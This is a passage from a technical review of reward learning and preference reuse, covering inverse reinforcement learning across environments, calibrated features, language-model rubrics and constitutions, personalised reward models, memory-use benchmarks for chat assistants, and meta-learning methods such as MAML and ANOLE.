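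In their example, Ana wants a mug on the shelf and not on the desk. In her first office, colleagues keep moving it, and it ends up on the desk 75% of the time whatever she does. In her second office, it ends up there 25% of the time, except that when the mug is already on the desk, one of her two actions makes it slightly more likely to stay. Ana has almost no influence in either office, so she acts almost at random. The opposite reward, under which she wants the mug on the desk, explains her behaviour nearly as well as the true one. Yet the two offices satisfy the rank condition as long as her influence isn't zero. In a third office, where she can decide whether a mug on the shelf stays there, a robot with the opposite reward would tend to take it down.

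Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour therefore replace the yes-or-no condition with an angle. In each environment, some changes to the reward have no effect on the best behaviour, and the angle measures how much these changes differ between two environments. If the angle θ is small, the second environment rules out little that the first did not. Their bound for any new environment is

loss in the new environment ≤ loss in the taught environments / (C × sin²(θ/2))

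where C depends on the problem. The bound is about 66 times looser at 10 degrees than at 90. A related result covers a reward learned in a single environment, which carries over to others that are similar enough.

This second result seems to contradict Skalse and Abate's finding that an arbitrarily small change can ruin a reward, but only Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour limit how far apart two candidate rewards can be. In the example of the counter and the table, a robot with a discount factor of 0.89 instead of 0.8 would gain only one point from the detour. Making the detour as attractive as before would require a bonus of 900 points, which a limit on the size of rewards could exclude.

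The guarantees are still weak in practice. With the most common form of the bonus for varied actions, the bound grows exponentially with how far ahead the expert looks. But the general trend did appear in a simulated grid where one expert faced a north wind and the other an east wind. Stronger winds made the angle larger, and the learned reward then worked better under a south wind.

### Choosing where to demonstrate

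If some environments reveal more than others, a robot can ask for demonstrations where they will be most useful. A laboratory can often change an object's weight or starting position easily, while each demonstration takes up a skilled person's time. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, November 2026) presents a method for choosing the environments in which to request demonstrations.

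The program first requests demonstrations from each available environment in turn, as a warm-up. It then estimates how sensitive the best behaviour in each environment is to the parts of the reward that are still uncertain, and requests the next demonstration where this sensitivity is greatest. After the warm-up, the guaranteed upper limit on the loss shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrations, regardless of the number of environments. An additional error may remain in environments outside the set, because good behaviour there can depend on parts of the reward that none of the available environments reveal.

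Villin and colleagues tested the method on small random environments with 20 states and five actions. They gave each program 100 demonstrations from a set of ten environments, then measured its worst loss across 1,000 new ones. The environments differed from one another about equally in some sets and unevenly in others.

| How the program learned | Worst loss (× 100), similar differences | Worst loss (× 100), uneven differences |
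|---|---|---|
| Active choice, no warm-up | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| Warm-up, then active choice | 2.93 | 13.63 |
| An earlier method of designing environments | 3.32 | 16.52 |
| Each environment in turn | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| One fixed environment | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| Copying behaviour from one environment | 15.05 | 20.01 |

A reward learned in one fixed environment did worse than copying the expert, so learning a reward is not enough to make a lesson reusable. Active choice helped most when the environments differed unevenly. In a second test with 100 mazes, the version of active choice without a warm-up needed 20 demonstrations to match the result of taking the mazes in turn with 100 demonstrations. It often chose mazes with no solution, where the expert can't reach any goal and wanders at random, which shows that she has no preference among the squares she can reach.

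The experts were simulated, and the program knew how consistently they acted. A person stuck in an impossible maze might give up or become annoyed, and neither reaction would reveal much about her reward. The method also requires environments small enough to list every state, which rules out a robot arm in a real kitchen.

### Calibrated features

So far, the person's reward has stayed the same while the results of actions changed. Cara, however, cares about closeness to the laptop only when the mug is full. Forsey-Smerek and colleagues keep her weights and add a correction to each concept. The corrected concept, called a calibrated feature, takes the original score and the full state of the scene and returns a new score between 0 and 1. The reward is a weighted sum of these new scores.

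The robot learns the correction by showing a person two scenes and asking in which one it better respects a single concept. If the concept is distance from the laptop, Cara picks an empty mug right beside the laptop over a full one in the same place. When both mugs are empty, she answers that the scenes are equal, even if one mug is much closer. Ben could give the same answers even though he cares little about the laptop, because the question is only about the concept. The robot then uses ordinary preference comparisons to learn how much each of them cares about the concept. Learning the concept separately from how much people care about it works only if they can ignore the second when judging the first.

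A small network computes each corrected score, and the program trains it with the Bradley–Terry formula. If P is the probability that the first scene better respects the concept, the loss for one answer is

−y log P − (1 − y) log(1 − P)

where y is 1 if the person chose the first scene, 0 if she chose the second, and 0.5 if she called them equal. An "equal" answer pulls the two scores together, as the pairs of starting points do in feature traces. The researchers gave these answers ten times the weight of the others, because they show the network when a concept has stopped mattering.

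Forsey-Smerek and colleagues tested the method on a simulated robot arm at a table with a stove, a laptop and a person. It carried one of three objects:

| Object | Concepts | Circumstances that change |
|---|---|---|
| Block | Distance to stove, distance to laptop, height above table | Stove heat, weight of block |
| Cup | Distance to stove, distance to laptop, angle of cup | Stove heat, fullness of cup |
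| Utensil | Distance to stove, distance to person, pointing at person | Stove heat, sharpness of utensil |

Each scene consisted of 23 numbers, and the program had to work out which of them affected a concept. The main comparison was with a network trained on the preferences of 10, 25 or 50 simulated users at once. As in meta-learning, this network has to learn the effect of circumstances from many examples. Both methods received 100 questions in advance when circumstances affected one concept, and 300 when they affected all three. They then learned ten new rewards from preference comparisons.

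With calibrated features, the program needed a tenth as many comparisons to reach the same accuracy. Its advantage was largest after 5 to 10 comparisons, at up to 15%, and narrowed when circumstances affected all three concepts. The test favoured calibrated features in some ways. The simulated users' rewards were weighted sums of corrected concepts, as the method assumes. When only one concept varied, the program was also told which one it was and used all 100 questions on it. The network trained on 50 users had only two questions per user to learn from.

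The corrections sometimes had gaps because the scenes were chosen at random, so the network failed to learn that distance to the stove is irrelevant when the stove is off. The researchers suggest filling such gaps by collecting feature traces within a single set of circumstances.

Twelve people then taught the robot their own views on how a utensil's sharpness should affect its distance from a person, and how heat should affect its distance from a stove. They answered 100 questions about each concept and rated the results without knowing which version was which. They preferred every corrected version to the original concept. Using 50 questions gave better results than 25, but using 100 made little difference beyond that. The participants judged pictures of the concepts and did not teach complete rewards, so the tenfold saving has been shown only with simulated users.

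For distance from a person, six of the twelve people shared a general pattern, while the other six described five different variations. For distance from the stove, seven shared a pattern and each of the other five had their own. A robot could start with the common pattern and often be roughly right, but with so few people, the true share who hold it could be well above or below half. If Ana taught her correction first, her family would still need to be able to change it.

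### From laptops to water-sensitive objects

Calibrated features adjust how much a known concept matters, but a robot can't use them to infer that a tablet is like a laptop. Demonstrations with one laptop fit both "avoid laptops" and "avoid liquids near water-sensitive objects". *GIFT* (Amin, Dennler and Bobu, March 2026) describes a system that uses a language model to choose between such interpretations and then applies the old reward to new objects.

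The system first compares Ana's demonstrations with ordinary movements in the same scenes, such as the shortest path. It gives the language model the measurements for both, including distances to objects, and a description of each measurement. The model then writes a sentence about what Ana seems to be trying to do. When a new object appears, the system uses the model to classify it as relevant or irrelevant to that purpose. The system replaces a relevant object with the familiar object that plays the same role, and labels an irrelevant one a distractor. For example, a glass of water near a tablet becomes a mug of coffee near a laptop, with everything in its original position. The robot scores this translated scene with its existing reward, without further training.

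Amin and colleagues tested GIFT on four simulated tasks with more than 50 objects that were absent from the demonstrations. The robot had to keep liquids away from water-sensitive objects, sweep paper items away from a spill, pack a backpack, and store things in a drawer. The last two tasks each had two versions, depending on what the person wanted, such as packing art supplies or reading material. The researchers measured how often the reward was higher for the right movement in a pair. GIFT beat the next best method by about 7% on the first two tasks and 20% on the others.

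The alternatives matched objects by appearance, by description, or by asking a language model without stating a purpose. After demonstrations with a paintbrush, matching by appearance added a broomstick and matching by description added a toothbrush. Both missed modelling clay, an art supply that doesn't resemble a paintbrush in appearance or description. Asking the language model without stating a purpose also missed many relevant objects. In a smaller test on a real robot arm, GIFT favoured packing the clay and storing a phone with the valuables.

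How abstract the purpose should be is an open problem. A paintbrush in a backpack fits both "pack art supplies", which includes clay, and "set aside painting supplies", which doesn't. Ana's demonstrations could likewise mean "keep coffee away from laptops", "keep liquids away from electronics" or "protect valuable things". The first purpose wouldn't protect the tablet, while the last might make the robot avoid a waterproof watch. Amin and colleagues report that language models vary unpredictably in how broadly they describe a purpose, and GIFT cannot abstain when uncertain. The experiments used GPT-4o. Newer models probably match objects more reliably, but they can't recover a distinction missing from the demonstrations.

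GIFT also treats relevance as all or nothing. A splash-proof tablet must count as either a laptop or a distractor, even if Ana would let a mug pass somewhat closer to it than to a laptop. The researchers suggest a scale instead. A scale would raise the question of saliency again, this time for objects Ana has never discussed.

### Giving a reason for each choice

Asking people why they made a choice removes some of the guesswork in learning their preferences. Suppose someone always prefers a robot to pick up the larger of two cubes, and the larger cube is always red. A reward model can predict every choice from colour alone, but it will then choose wrongly when the larger cube is blue. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, March 2026) introduces ReCouPLe, a method that adds a short reason to each comparison, such as "the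 cube is larger".

A language model with fixed parameters turns the reason into a list of numbers, which the program treats as a direction in space. A trainable network represents each movement as a point in the same space, and the program splits that point into a part along the reason's direction and a remainder:

part along the reason = (movement · reason / ‖reason‖²) × reason

The program multiplies each part by the numbers for the task description, such as "pick the larger cube", to get two partial rewards that add up to the full reward. Suppose the partial reward for the reason is 1.5 for the preferred movement and 0.5 for the other, while the remainders are worth 0.8 and 0.1. The program predicts the choice from 1.5 and 0.5 alone, which gives the preferred movement a probability of 73%. The stricter of two versions also penalises the squared gap between the remainders, here 0.49, so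 that colour can't explain the choice. The looser version only requires the reason to account for more of the difference than everything else does. Another penalty keeps the reason from accounting for the whole reward.

Tasks can therefore share concepts by name. If people give "avoids collisions" as a reason in one task, the program uses the same direction when that reason comes up in another.

Hwang and colleagues trained the program on tasks with cubes of two colours and then swapped the colours. They also trained it on pushing a block with and without a wall in the way, and on picking up and placing a block with the wall there. They then tested it on picking and placing without the wall. The table compares the stricter version with a model trained on the same choices without reasons. Each number is the share of pairs in which the model favoured the right movement, so guessing would score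 about 0.5.

| Test | Choices only | Choices with reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Pick the larger cube, two training tasks | 0.600 | 0.820 |
| The same from camera images | 0.167 | 0.707 |
| The same from images, four training tasks | 0.533 | 0.960 |
| Pull the larger cube, four training tasks | 0.907 | 0.860 |
| Pick and place without a wall (new task) | 0.547 | 0.663 |

The score of 0.167 is far below chance because the model had learned colour and so usually chose the wrong cube. Reasons prevented most of these errors but slightly lowered accuracy on the pulling task. The improvement on the new task is modest because the model still favoured the wrong movement in about a third of pairs. In the two-task test, removing the penalties on the remainder cut average accuracy after the colour swap from 0.87 to 0.73, so most of the benefit came from preventing other properties from explaining the choice.

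People wouldn't have to explain every choice. When the researchers supplied reasons for only a quarter of the comparisons, accuracy on picking the larger cube was 0.783, close to the 0.820 achieved with reasons for every comparison. Using 16 different phrasings instead of one raised accuracy to 0.867.

All of these reasons were simulated. For the cubes, the researchers attached a true reason to every choice. For the other tasks, a program picked one component of the known reward, favouring those that had contributed most to the choice. Real people may give a vague reason, or a plausible one they came up with afterwards. The stricter version also shares a weakness with the method that Peng and colleagues tried on mushrooms, because it pushes the influence of every unmentioned difference between the two movements towards zero.

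## Preferences stored in words and reused by language assistants

Ana asks a chat assistant to draft an email, finds the draft too long and tells it to be brief. The assistant saves a note, "Ana prefers brief replies", and reads it before every later conversation. A month later, she asks how to take a new blood thinner safely. In a brief reply, the assistant would tell her to take one tablet at the same time each day. In a fuller reply, it would also explain what to do about a missed dose and which painkillers to avoid. Ana wants the fuller reply, but the note steers the assistant toward the brief one.

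The note is a taught concept kept as text. Ana's feature traces produced a function that scored closeness directly, whereas a language model has to interpret the note every time it reads it. Rules, user profiles, rubrics (checklists for grading replies) and the sentence GIFT writes about a person's purpose also have to be interpreted each time. Reusing such a text takes five steps. A person or program extracts it from feedback, and the system stores it, retrieves it for a new request, decides whether it applies, and uses it to write or judge a reply. The extraction went wrong in Ana's case because she complained about an email and the note covers everything, though a later step could still correct the mistake.

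### Extracting rules from choices

People rarely state their rules, so researchers have tried to recover them from preference comparisons. In constitutional AI, a language model gives feedback according to a list of written principles called a constitution. In *Inverse Constitutional AI*, Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024) reversed this process by starting from people's choices and looking for a short constitution that would let a language model reproduce them.

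Their program shows a language model two replies and the person's choice, and asks for principles that would explain it, such as "select the more polite output". It groups principles with similar meanings and keeps one from each group. The model then applies every remaining principle to every comparison, either voting for a reply or marking the principle as irrelevant. The program drops principles that are relevant to fewer than 10% of the comparisons and ranks the rest by correct votes minus incorrect ones. The highest-ranked principles become the constitution.

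Language models already share many common preferences and can predict ordinary choices without a constitution. Findeis and colleagues therefore reversed all the choices in AlpacaEval, a set of 648 comparisons judged by people, and extracted a constitution of principles from half of them. The model matched 61% of the reversed choices in the other half with the constitution and 34% without it. The constitution evidently conveyed preferences the model would not have guessed.

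Some extracted principles are too specific to be worth reusing, such as one that favoured replies engaging with the user's interest in Sahawiq, a hot sauce. *Decoding Human Preferences in Alignment* (2025) gives this example and proposes prompting the model for more general principles. *CDRRM* (2026) describes a stricter filter, which keeps a rubric only if a model applying it reaches the person's original choice. *OpenRubrics* (2025) draws on both general and specialist datasets to get rubrics that work across subjects. In *Auto-Rubric* (2025), 1.5% of the data was enough to find a compact set of rubrics, because the remaining comparisons largely repeated the same criteria. This is encouraging for reuse, although such a small sample could easily miss a criterion that matters to only a few people.

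Poor rubrics can make a judge model less accurate than it would be without any. In *C2* (2026), this happened when a trained judge used rubrics it had written itself. The remedy was to train the judge with both helpful and misleading rubrics. In *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence*, Liu and Wang (2026) found that further training made their rubric generator better at predicting choices but lowered the fidelity of its rubrics, so accurate predictions don't guarantee good rubrics. They also warn that rubrics derived from particular replies may not generalise to others.

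### When the reader or the user changes

Findeis and colleagues tested personal constitutions on two users of Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare replies from anonymous models. The users had made only 9 and 12 choices. Each constitution helped predict its own user's choices but transferred poorly to the other user's. The same happened with two groups from PRISM, a dataset of conversations about values and controversial topics. One group's principles favoured concise replies, while the other's often favoured more detailed descriptions. The researchers had picked users and groups that were known to differ, and they tested each constitution on the choices it came from, so the results show that rules can fail to transfer but not how often.

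Some rules hold across datasets better than others. Favouring numbered lists predicted the right choice in 62% to 73% of relevant comparisons in AlpacaEval, Chatbot Arena and PRISM. Favouring neutrality over information predicted the right choice 58% of the time in PRISM but only 41% in Chatbot Arena, where the opposite rule would have worked better.

The same rule can also have different effects when different models apply it. In *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026) had six language models apply the same principles. When two models both considered a principle relevant, they favoured the same reply about 72% of the time, compared with 50% expected from guessing. When a model repeated the task, it agreed with its earlier choices 81% of the time, so some of the disagreement between models came from differences in interpretation.

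The principles also did not specify how to combine several votes into one verdict. A language model that read the whole constitution agreed with a simple majority vote over the same principles only 73% of the time. Rewriting vague principles using counterexamples raised this to 78% but barely improved agreement between models. A list of principles names concepts without giving their weights, so the model that reads it has to supply the weights and part of the meaning. If the company behind Ana's assistant replaces the model, "be brief" may start to mean something else even though nobody has edited the note.

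### P-GenRM and user prototypes

The missing weights matter when Ana asks about her medicine. Suppose that for emails her weights are 2 for brevity and 1 for completeness. A brief medical reply scores 0.9 for brevity and 0.3 for completeness, and a fuller one scores 0.2 and 0.9. With the email weights, their rewards are 2.1 and 1.3, so the Bradley–Terry formula gives a 69% chance that she prefers the brief reply. If her weights for medical questions are 0.5 and 3, the rewards are 1.35 and 2.8, and she has an 81% chance of preferring the fuller reply.

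In *P-GenRM*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained a reward model that writes new criteria and weights for every request. It receives the request, three of the user's earlier choices and any preferences she has stated. It first describes what she seems to want in this situation, then lists weighted criteria and scores each reply against them. When one user asked for music recommendations, the model gave 30 of 100 points to helpfulness, 20 to factual accuracy and 10 to creativity. When the same user asked whether people are responsible for their immoral actions, the model left out creativity and gave 15 points to exploring several viewpoints.

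Because the reasoning is in words, people can check it for mistakes. In the second example, the model writes that the user's rating for values "jumps to 30" on ethical topics, but then gives values and tone only 5 points.

Training had three stages. The model first learned from evaluations written by OpenAI's o3 model, after the researchers had filtered them. It then practised writing its own, with

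training reward = 0.5 × coverage of the user's preferences + 1 × correct choice

Another language model rated from 0 to 1 how well the evaluation covered the user's explicit preferences, and a correct choice counted as 1. In the last stage, the researchers gradually added harder comparisons and rewarded only correct choices. Without the second and third stages, accuracy on the Chatbot Arena data fell from 72.7% to 66.8%.

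Three choices reveal little about a person, so P-GenRM also borrows from similar users. The program converts each written description of a user's preferences into a list of numbers and sorts the descriptions into 50 groups. The centre of each group is a user prototype, which the program adjusts to make it better at predicting the members' choices. For a new user, the program finds the nearest prototype, selects the most similar users and scores the replies according to their preferences too. It also scores the replies several times for the user herself, because each attempt may infer slightly different preferences. Then

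final score = average of her own scores + average of similar users' scores

The user's own average score and the average from similar users count equally, so similar users can outweigh the user's own preference. If Ana's scores average 7 for reply A and 6 for reply B, while those of similar users average 5 and 7, reply B has the higher total, 13 to 12.

Zhang and colleagues tested the model on choices selected as difficult and highly personal, made by 131 Chatbot Arena users and 720 PRISM participants. They compared it with an ordinary reward model and with SynthesizeMe, an earlier method that writes one fixed persona per user. The table shows how often each version picked the reply the user had preferred when built on a language model with 8 billion parameters.

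| Method | Chatbot Arena | PRISM |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward model, the same for everyone | 67.2% | 63.3% |
| SynthesizeMe with a trained reward model | 69.8% | 62.8% |
| P-GenRM, one scoring | 72.7% | 65.3% |
| P-GenRM, 16 scorings for the user | 73.9% | 66.7% |
| P-GenRM, 32 scorings for the user | 75.6% | 67.7% |
| P-GenRM, 16 for the user and 8 from similar users | 75.9% | 68.1% |
| P-GenRM, 16 for the user and 16 from similar users | 72.6% | 64.6% |
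| P-GenRM, 8 from similar users only | 66.9% | 57.7% |

Writing criteria for each request helped, though on PRISM a single scoring beat the ordinary reward model by only two points. Adding eight similar users to 16 personal scorings improved the results, but 32 personal scorings alone did almost as well. The main advantage of borrowing from similar users may therefore be that it takes less computation. Similar users were a poor substitute for the person herself, and including too many reduced accuracy.

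P-GenRM also needs a history of earlier choices. On Chatbot Arena, its accuracy was 59.8% with one earlier choice, 64.6% with two and 72.7% with three, while a fourth brought no further improvement. On PRISM, accuracy was not noticeably worse for small groups than for large ones. The groups ranged from 18 to 930 examples, and accuracy averaged over groups was 65.2%, almost the same as the overall accuracy.

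The researchers also tested P-GenRM on LaMP-QA, a set of questions from users it had not seen in training. Each reward model saw three of a user's past interactions and ranked answers from six language models. P-GenRM's rankings had an average correlation of 0.638 with the reference ranking, compared with 0.619 for a far larger model. That lead is small. With only six items to rank, the smallest possible change in the ranking for one of the three topics would shift the average by the same amount. Language models also produced the reference ranking, so this is weak evidence about how well P-GenRM serves new people.

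### Storing and retrieving memories

P-GenRM works from a user's past choices, whereas many chat assistants store a sentence like Ana's note. *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that assistants increasingly place saved memories directly in the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's message. Ana's note would then be present in every conversation. Other systems select stored text for each request. *Support Vector Rubrics* (2026), for example, describes a selector that picks the most relevant rubrics from a stored bank.

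Searching does not always keep irrelevant memories out. *OP-Bench* (Hu, Long and colleagues, 2026) uses 1,700 test questions based on long dialogues with 20 users. The questions test for three kinds of over-personalisation: irrelevant personal references, excessive agreement with the user, and repetition of the same details. Adding a memory system lowered a model's scores by 26% to 61%. The systems retrieved memories even when none were related to the question. The models' attention to the memories was then more than twice their attention to the question, after adjustment for length.

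Better recall did not prevent over-personalisation. With GPT-4o-mini, a memory system called MEMOS scored 78 on a recall test, compared with 49 for a simple search. On the over-personalisation test, where higher scores are better, MEMOS scored 42 and the simple search scored 56.

Pulipaka and colleagues gave 18 models questions about one part of a user's life together with memories from other parts. The median model let irrelevant memories affect its answers in 53% of cases, and the problem was worst when memories about education affected answers about health. The researchers had searched for cases that made models fail, so the 53% figure is not an estimate of how often this happens in everyday use. They also tested whether models used helpful memories, since an assistant that ignored all memories would otherwise look perfect. GPT-5.2 was least affected by irrelevant memories, but Claude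 Opus 4.5 made the best use of helpful ones.

### Deciding whether a preference applies

An assistant that retrieves the right memory still has to judge whether to use it. *BenchPreS* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on formal messages, such as a letter to a tax official, for users whose saved preferences included jokes, emojis and nicknames. All ten models could recall every preference, but Gemini 3 Pro applied 86% of the unsuitable ones. GPT-5.2 had the best balance, applying 41% of the unsuitable preferences and 87% of the suitable ones. Instructing Gemini 3 Pro to suppress unsuitable preferences reduced its use of them to 13%, while its use of suitable ones fell only from 89% to 85%.

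When answering Ana's medical question, the assistant should follow the note only partly. *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (Feng, Gan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three uses of a preference. If "be brief" dominates, Ana gets the one-line reply. If it supports the reply, she gets every instruction and warning in short sentences. If the assistant ignores it, she gets the usual explanation. When the right answer was to ignore a single preference, people recognised this 86% of the time, compared with 12% for GPT-5 and 38% for DeepSeek-V3.

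Feng and colleagues propose that the assistant should consider why a user with a given preference would phrase her request as she did:

P(intent given request and memory) ∝ P(request given intent and memory) × P(intent given memory)

Suppose that, based on the note, there is a 70% chance that Ana wants the brief reply and a 30% chance that she wants the fuller one. There might be a 10% chance that she would ask the assistant to "explain how to take this safely" if she wanted the brief reply, and a 50% chance if she wanted the fuller one. Multiplying gives 0.07 for the brief reply and 0.15 for the fuller one, so once she has asked this, the chance that she wants the fuller reply is 0.15/0.22, or about 68%. This kind of reasoning improved the models' accuracy by about 35% and fixed nearly 80% of known failures in a commercial assistant. It only works if the request contains a clue, which it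 wouldn't if Ana had typed only the name of the drug.

Newer models still have difficulty judging when a preference applies. *PairPref* (Lu, Wu and Zhang, 2026) contains 1,227 pairs of situations. The user's preference and request are the same in both situations, but the preference should guide the reply in only one. In one test, models chose from four replies, and in the other they wrote their own. A model succeeded on a pair only if it handled both situations correctly. The last column shows how often models relied on the preference in both of the replies they wrote.

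| Model | Success when choosing | Success when writing | Used the preference in both written replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.4% | 9.3% | 88.7% |
| Kimi K3 | 59.5% | 10.6% | 83.6% |
| GLM-5.3 | 58.4% | 5.7% | 90.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 57.9% | 17.9% | 71.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 57.9% | 18.3% | 75.1% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 55.2% | 13.5% | 81.3% |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 54.1% | 12.7% | 81.2% |
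| Grok 4.6 | 23.6% | 3.6% | 92.0% |

In one pair, a user who drinks only hand-poured coffee has only enough credit at a market for coffee from the self-serve urn. Claude Opus 5 correctly chose the reply recommending the urn coffee. But when it wrote its own reply, it told the user to skip the urn and visit another shop later.

The two success rates were scored differently, so the gap between them is only a rough guide. Lu and colleagues also excluded replies that offered one option for each possibility, which a real user might find helpful. Even so, the models often failed to act on a distinction they could recognise. A relevance filter would not have helped, because one marked the preference as relevant in both situations for 98.6% of pairs.

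A stricter instruction raised GPT-6 Astra's success rate in writing by only 8.9 percentage points, from 17.9% to 26.8%. Instructions probably worked better in the tests by Yoon and colleagues because a letter to a tax official is obviously formal, whereas the coffee problem requires the model to work out what the user can afford. Ana's question is more like the coffee problem, since nothing in it shows that a brief reply would leave out something important.

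### Whether people want their memories used

The benchmarks above rely on researchers' judgements of when a preference applies. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), 87 people instead judged replies to questions from their own ChatGPT histories. The same model wrote both replies in each pair but had access to the person's saved memories for only one. When the model was told to use memories where appropriate, participants preferred the reply with memories in 39% of comparisons and the one without in 42%. When it was told to personalise wherever possible, the figures were 35% and 49%. Participants more often preferred Claude Opus 5's replies with memories (48% against 37%) but Gemini 3.1 Pro's replies without them (60% against 31%). The researchers had selected questions where memories made a substantial difference, so the figures don't describe everyday use.

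Automatic judges favoured personalisation more than participants did. Among comparisons with a clear preference, GPT-5.2 chose the reply with memories 67% of the time, and participants chose it 45% of the time. Training an assistant on this judge's choices would produce more personalisation than people want.

The study also separated written criteria from their weights. A language model extracted about a dozen criteria, such as whether the reply made unjustified assumptions about the user. A judge model that read the criteria predicted 59.6% of clear preferences. When the program instead learned the weights from other people's choices, accuracy on held-out users rose to 72.8%, close to the 74% of strong preferences that participants themselves repeated three days later. The largest weights were for headings and length, and a reply with memories did better when it was longer than the alternative.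 With only 291 comparisons, the exact weights are uncertain, but the results suggest that written criteria can be useful even when a model cannot infer from them how much each one matters.

### Editing and checking a stored sentence

Ana can correct her note without giving new examples. She might change it to "Be brief in emails. In medical explanations, keep every instruction and warning but leave out padding." The change limits where brevity applies and clarifies what she means by it. Ben can read the note before deciding whether to adopt it.

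Even a readable rule may give the wrong reason for people's choices. Findeis and colleagues point out that several constitutions can explain the same data equally well, and that a good fit does not show people followed any of them. Nobody can confirm the reasons behind thousands of anonymous choices, whereas Ana can object to a note about herself.

Even after the note is edited, its effect depends on the model that reads it. One model might cut a reassuring sentence about side effects as padding, while another keeps it. A developer could store a few of Ana's choices alongside the note and check that the assistant still reproduces them whenever the underlying model changes. These choices would have to cover medical questions as well as emails, because a check based only on emails would not reveal that the assistant had started to drop warnings.

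## Meta-learning from many earlier tasks and people

Meta-learning uses earlier tasks or people to prepare a model to learn about a new one from a few examples. When Ben gets his own robot, its program could already have learned from Ana and a thousand other people, so it would need only a few of Ben's choices.

Meta-learning treats each person or task as one learning problem and trains the model to adapt to new ones. For each person, the program sets aside some of their choices. In the inner step, it adapts a copy of the model to the remaining choices, then checks how well the copy predicts the ones it set aside. In the outer step, it changes the model's starting parameters so that the copies would have predicted better after adapting. It repeats this for many people and keeps only the starting parameters.

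### The MAML update

Chelsea Finn, Pieter Abbeel and Sergey Levine introduced the best-known version, model-agnostic meta-learning (MAML), in 2017. If θ is the starting point and θᵢ is the copy for person i, the two steps are

θᵢ = θ − α × (gradient of person i's loss at θ)

new θ = θ − β × (gradient with respect to θ of the summed losses of all θᵢ on the choices set aside)

The loss is the usual −log P of each choice, the gradient is the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and α and β are the step sizes.

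Suppose the starting weights are −1 for closeness to the laptop and −1 for path length. Ben chooses route A, which scores 0.8 for closeness and 0.2 for length, over route B, which scores 0.1 and 0.5. The starting weights give the routes rewards of −1.0 and −0.6, so the model had given his choice a probability of only 40%. With the Bradley–Terry formula, the inner step becomes

new weights = old weights + α × (1 − P(chosen)) × (scores of chosen − scores of rejected)

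If α is 1, the weight on closeness rises by 0.6 × 0.7 to −0.58, and the weight on length falls by 0.6 × 0.3 to −1.18. Route A now has a probability of 49%. The weight on closeness is now nearer to Ben's true weight of −0.2, but the weight on length, which was already correct at −1, is now wrong. The step changes both weights because one choice isn't enough to tell which was wrong.

The program then tests the adapted weights on a choice it had set aside, in which Ben preferred a route with closeness 0.6 and length 0.3 to one with closeness 0.2 and length 0.6. The adapted weights give this choice a probability of 53%, up from 48%. The outer step calculates how slightly different starting weights would have changed that probability. If β is 0.1, it moves the starting weights to about −0.98 and −1.01. In practice, the program adds up the changes from several people before it moves the starting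 weights.

MAML optimizes the starting weights only for how well they predict after adaptation, so a good starting point may predict badly by itself. Ordinary pretraining would instead look for weights that predict everyone's choices as well as possible without adaptation.

### Early versions in robotics

In *Learning a Prior over Intent via Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Xu, Ratner and colleagues (2018) used MAML to learn rewards from demonstrations. Their network computed rewards from images, without an expert's list of concepts. They trained it on 1,004 tasks in simulated homes, where an agent had to find an object, such as a cup, or fetch it and take it somewhere else. The network then received five demonstrations of each new task. The table shows how often the agent succeeded when it followed the learned reward.

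| Starting point | Finding, familiar homes | Fetching, familiar homes | Finding, new homes | Fetching, new homes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random (learning from scratch) | 87.9% | 42.4% | 89.9% | 48.1% |
| Ordinary pretraining | 83.7% | 37.3% | 89.7% | 38.3% |
| Meta-learning | 90.7% | 52.3% | 91.0% | 56.3% |
| Meta-learning, before adaptation | 35.3% | 6.0% | 34.6% | 4.3% |

Ordinary pretraining on the same tasks was worse than no pretraining, an effect called negative transfer. The meta-learned starting point rarely worked before adaptation but adapted best. It helped most when examples were scarce. In a simpler environment viewed from above, learning from scratch caught up once the network had 20 or more demonstrations.

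Hejna and Sadigh (2022), in *Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL*, replaced demonstrations with preference comparisons. They pretrained a reward model on ten robot tasks and tested it on six others, such as closing a window. Their method solved almost all of the six with a twentieth of the comparisons that an earlier method, PEBBLE, used. PEBBLE needed 25,000 comparisons to learn to open a drawer, and a twentieth of that is still more than a thousand. A program, rather than a person, answered the comparisons in these tests and the 1.5 million used for pretraining (6,000 for each of 25 variations of each of the ten tasks).

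Four people then taught a simulated arm to reach a hidden target, using 48 comparisons per method. All four got better results with the meta-learned model than with PEBBLE. Performance began to decline when fewer than about 75% of a person's answers agreed with the true reward.

*Efficient Meta Reinforcement Learning for Preference-based Fast Adaptation* (Ren, Liu and colleagues, 2022) introduces ANOLE, a method that adapts without changing any weights, using only ten comparisons per task and allowing for wrong answers. ANOLE draws a pool of candidate goals, such as different running directions, and predicts how someone with each goal would answer. It keeps the candidate with the fewest wrong predictions.

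ANOLE's method for choosing questions comes from the Rényi–Ulam game, in which one player guesses what another is thinking of by asking yes-or-no questions, and some of the answers may be false. Suppose there are ten questions and up to two false answers. Each candidate goal starts with 1 + 10 + 45 = 56 points, one for each way that none, one or two of the answers could be false. After the first answer, a candidate consistent with it keeps 46 points, and one that isn't keeps 10. Dropping candidates after a single inconsistent answer would eliminate the true goal as soon as the person gave a false answer. ANOLE looks for a question that will remove many points whichever answer it gets.

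When 20% of the answers were wrong, ANOLE adapted better than other methods that also had ten questions. Ren and colleagues don't report how many questions the other methods would have needed to match it, so ANOLE's reduction in questions can't be compared with Hejna and Sadigh's factor of 20. ANOLE also worked well in a small test with human answers, 6.2% of which were wrong, but the goals were simple, such as running forwards or backwards. The method assumes that only the reward changes from task to task, so it can't adapt if actions start to have different results.

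### Meta Reward Modeling

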